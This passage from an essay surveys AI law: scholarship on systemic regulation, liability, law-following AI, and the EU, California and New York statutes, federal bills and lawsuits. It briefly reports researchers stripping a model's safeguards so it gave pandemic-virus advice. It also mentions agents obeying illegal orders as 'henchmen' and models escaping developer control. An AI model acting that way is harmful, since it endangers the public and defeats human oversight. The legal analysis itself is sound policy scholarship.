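*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) argues that governments should regulate AI as a technology, starting with research and development. American law more often regulates particular uses of a product, as with speed limits for cars and marketing restrictions for tobacco. The paper opens with an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The altered model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating a deadly pandemic virus.

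They give four reasons. Some risks exist wherever a system operates, because its designers cannot fully predict or understand it. There are so many risks that passing a separate law for each would be slow and leave gaps. Users may adapt a general-purpose system in ways its developer never intended, and once it is public, copies are easy to make and hard to trace. Finally, regulators cannot foresee every new harm, so reviewing whole systems would catch some that nobody had thought to prohibit.

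Because the harms and benefits of AI are so uncertain, Arbel, Tokson and Lin recommend a maximin approach, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. They favor requiring approval before release, and think the clearest targets for regulation or prohibition are systems that improve themselves, open-source systems and systems connected to many physical tools. They do not want to ban AI research, and compare their plan to the rules on nuclear reactors and deadly viruses. But maximin ignores how likely each result is, so someone who imagined a plague that only advanced AI could cure might use the same reasoning to oppose regulation.

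This idea does better than Weil's on Aagaard's test. Powerful AI systems are general-purpose, hard to inspect, easy to copy and increasingly able to act without supervision. Other technologies have some of these features, but hardly any has all of them, and together they affect whether a rule aimed at users comes too late. But Arbel, Tokson and Lin also include discrimination, fraud, unemployment and loss of privacy among the harms they discuss. They want a broad political coalition and think attention to present harms complements attention to future ones. Their argument therefore supports a general field of AI law more than one limited to large-scale harm. Some of their examples, such as biased hiring software, do not involve general-purpose systems.

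Margot Kaminski suggests in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that the new law of AI has become a form of risk regulation. AI harms are often widespread, hard to trace to a cause, or still in the future, and lawsuits handle such harms badly. Kaminski warns that risk regulation brings "policy baggage", meaning problems already familiar from other fields. Environmental law has regulated risk for decades, so this approach connects AI law to older fields more than it sets it apart.

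### Agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, such a rule might leave nobody responsible. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two familiar solutions. Courts could treat an AI program as if it had intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also hold the people behind it to a standard of reasonable care, regardless of intent.

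Responsibility would always fall on people and companies. A company that used AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same high duty of care as one that employed human advisers. In the chatbot case, the company that trained the model, the one that adjusted it and the one that offered it to the public would each have duties suited to its role, like the makers of a product's parts.

Ayres and Balkin explain that defamation law protects some careless speakers because fear of lawsuits might discourage valuable speech. An AI program has no such fear, but its owner might, and could respond by restricting what users can learn. They reply that the law does not excuse a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear the speech, so listeners' interests do not justify a more lenient standard for AI either.

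Balkin argued in 2015 that technologies have no essential qualities, and the 2024 article says only that current AI programs lack human-like intentions. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's actions as intentional. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and formed strategies, and offer factors for deciding when such behavior should count as intention under a particular legal rule. They apply these factors to wrongful death claims against a chatbot company, and do not think this approach requires making AI a legal person.

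AI's lack of human intentions affects criminal law, copyright and free speech law, so it easily meets Aagaard's requirement of a common, legally relevant feature. It is less distinctive, because corporations also lack a single human mind, and Ayres and Balkin point to the law's experience with corporations. Their detailed examples are defamation and copyright infringement. The lack of intentions could help unify the law of AI, but it does little to separate catastrophes from ordinary injuries.

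### Duties for the machine itself

An AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks on a computer, can do things that would be crimes if a person did them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, worry about agents that serve their users loyally and obey the law only when breaking it would cost the user something. They call these agents "AI henchmen". The danger is greatest in government, where human employees may refuse an illegal order but henchmen would carry it out. Lawsuits offer little protection there, because legal immunities often shield officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose the following:

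1. The law would treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties even if they have no rights.
2. Developers would design agents to refuse illegal instructions. Earlier scholars imagined translating statutes into computer code, but current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language.
3. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in a high-stakes setting, such as government, would first have to show that it followed the law.

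O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law, and might let an agent do something that could turn out to be illegal.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan describes a problem with enforcing the law against AI agents. For two thousand years the law has given legal personality to nonhuman entities, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no identifiable human behind it. Rajagopalan is criticizing proposals for legal personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose personhood, but the enforcement problem applies to their proposal too. A duty imposed on software has little effect unless someone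 is held responsible when the software breaches it. In practice that would often be the developer or the user, and the new duty would then work much like ordinary product regulation.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider research field that includes this proposal. Researchers in this field use legal rules as a guide to what AI systems should do. They also borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation, such as reasoning from earlier cases, for situations that a system's instructions do not cover. Finally, they use legal structures, such as the law on people who act for others, as models for making AI systems trustworthy.

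The main argument for this approach is legitimacy. Companies currently write most of the principles their models follow, whereas democratic legislatures make law in public. But legal conduct can be harmful, so Kolt and colleagues consider obedience to law a minimum. They also leave open the familiar question of whose law should apply when the developer, the server, the user and the person affected are in different countries. Jonathan Zittrain, whose internet law students started Harvard's cyberlaw clinic, is a co-author.

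Law-following AI is the best of these candidates under Aagaard's test. It starts from the new fact that a product can read a law and act on it, though no court can usefully fine or imprison that product. This creates a recurring tradeoff between loyalty to the user and obedience to the law, which makers of ordinary products never had to consider. A duty to build law-following agents would be a distinctive rule, but the laws the agents followed would still come from other fields and would cover petty theft as well as mass murder. Legal alignment as a whole looks more like a method, such as law and economics, than a field.

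### The laws on the most powerful models

Legislatures have come closer than theorists to creating a body of law on large-scale AI harm. The table compares the three main laws with an influential California bill that failed. The thresholds are based on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main coverage | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most capable, also testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and security |
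| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
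| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors |

The European rules are the strictest of the three that became law. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is more. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish how they will manage catastrophic risks and to follow those plans, without requiring them to meet a particular standard of safety.

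SB 53, however, contains a definition that older fields lack. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as expert help with making a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Kolt and colleagues point out that both state laws also cover conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This wording does not imply that a machine can commit a crime, but it leaves open what state of mind the hypothetical human should be assumed to have. Ayres and Balkin set out to solve that problem.

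These statutes pass Aagaard's test more convincingly than the research agenda does. They regulate the same kind of developer, respond to the same fear of rare but enormous harm, and involve the same tradeoff between learning about dangers early and burdening a new industry. They also have similar rules, including requirements for safety plans and incident reports. But there are few rules so far, and regulators and courts have had little time to interpret them.

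### What scholars can take credit for

The best-documented scholarly influence is on SB 53. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it concentrated on the largest models and did not consider whether a system was used in a risky setting. His position was the opposite of what Arbel, Tokson and Lin had recommended that year. Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, had already introduced SB 53 as a bill on whistleblowers. In July he added safety disclosures and incident reports to it, citing the experts' work.

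A legal scholar therefore helped shape at least two parts of the act. But Cuéllar was one of three leaders whom the governor had chosen, and they recommended standard regulatory tools. Cuéllar's connection to the new field's literature came after the law, when he joined Kolt and colleagues as a co-author. The field's organizers were more directly connected to SB 1047, because the Center for AI Safety, which hosted the 2023 workshop, co-sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm.

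The wording about conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it may not have come from work on law-following AI. SB 1047 contained a similar phrase in 2024, a year before O'Keefe and colleagues published their article. O'Keefe had posted early versions of the idea online in 2022, but there is no evidence that legislators relied on them. Kolt and colleagues cite the wording as support for their approach but do not claim credit for it.

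Weil has probably had some influence too, but it is hard to trace. An event listing from Harvard College (2026) says that he regularly consults with legislators, but it doesn't name any provision that resulted. In Europe, the clearest example of influence is LawAI's advice on the code of practice, but that came after the AI Act had passed.

### Federal bills and the fight over state law

Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

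- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much as Arbel, Tokson and Lin recommended.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

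The liability provision would do part of what Weil and Ayres and Balkin want, whether or not its drafters read them.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, but other politicians have tried to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Arbel and colleagues had listed that constitutional question in their agenda less than two years earlier. An executive order alone cannot override a state statute, so preemption still depends on Congress or the courts. AI companies, like carmakers in the 1960s, have a reason to prefer one mild federal rule.

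The horse objection matters in practice here because anyone who wants to preempt state AI law has to define it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The subjects included deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and AI systems that go rogue, but the media called all of it "AI legislation". A preemption law that used the phrase as loosely could cancel rules on deepfakes along with rules on catastrophes. This gives Rozenshtein, who co-authored the 2024 agenda, a practical reason to want clearer categories.

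Experts surveyed before most of these events expected little from the federal government. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report a Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds so that its members can reconsider. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy judged, over three rounds, how desirable and how feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were as ways of giving developers reasons to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

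The experts were unsure about most of the categories and became more skeptical about feasibility over the rounds. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. Mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. The experts considered comprehensive federal measures unlikely in the next five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on steps that do not need the federal government, and on smaller improvements such as legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

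The study records the opinions of a small panel and does not measure whether any of these policies work. Its ratings also don't show whether an expert who rejected mandatory audits thought they were a bad idea or only that they had no chance of passing. The panel's preferences nevertheless fit what happened in California later that year, when a bill based on disclosure became law a year after a bill with audits had failed. Three serious federal proposals in late 2026 make its forecast about Congress look less certain, but none has passed.

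### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have developed doctrine on catastrophic AI risk by early December 2026. So far, courts have mostly applied older law to individual injuries. Ayres and Balkin mention Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said someone had accused him of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation principles, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. The same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her suit against Character Technologies over the suicide of her son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for some of her claims, and the parties later settled.

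On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They seek to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

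The nonprofits must first show standing. California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the catastrophe has not happened. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations by holding that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count as a loss. The plaintiffs would then have to persuade a judge that developing these models is unfair, even though the legislature considered the same danger in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure rather than halt development. A ruling in their favor would be the first court decision to treat the risk of an AI catastrophe as a legal wrong in itself, but it would rest on a general statute about business practices.
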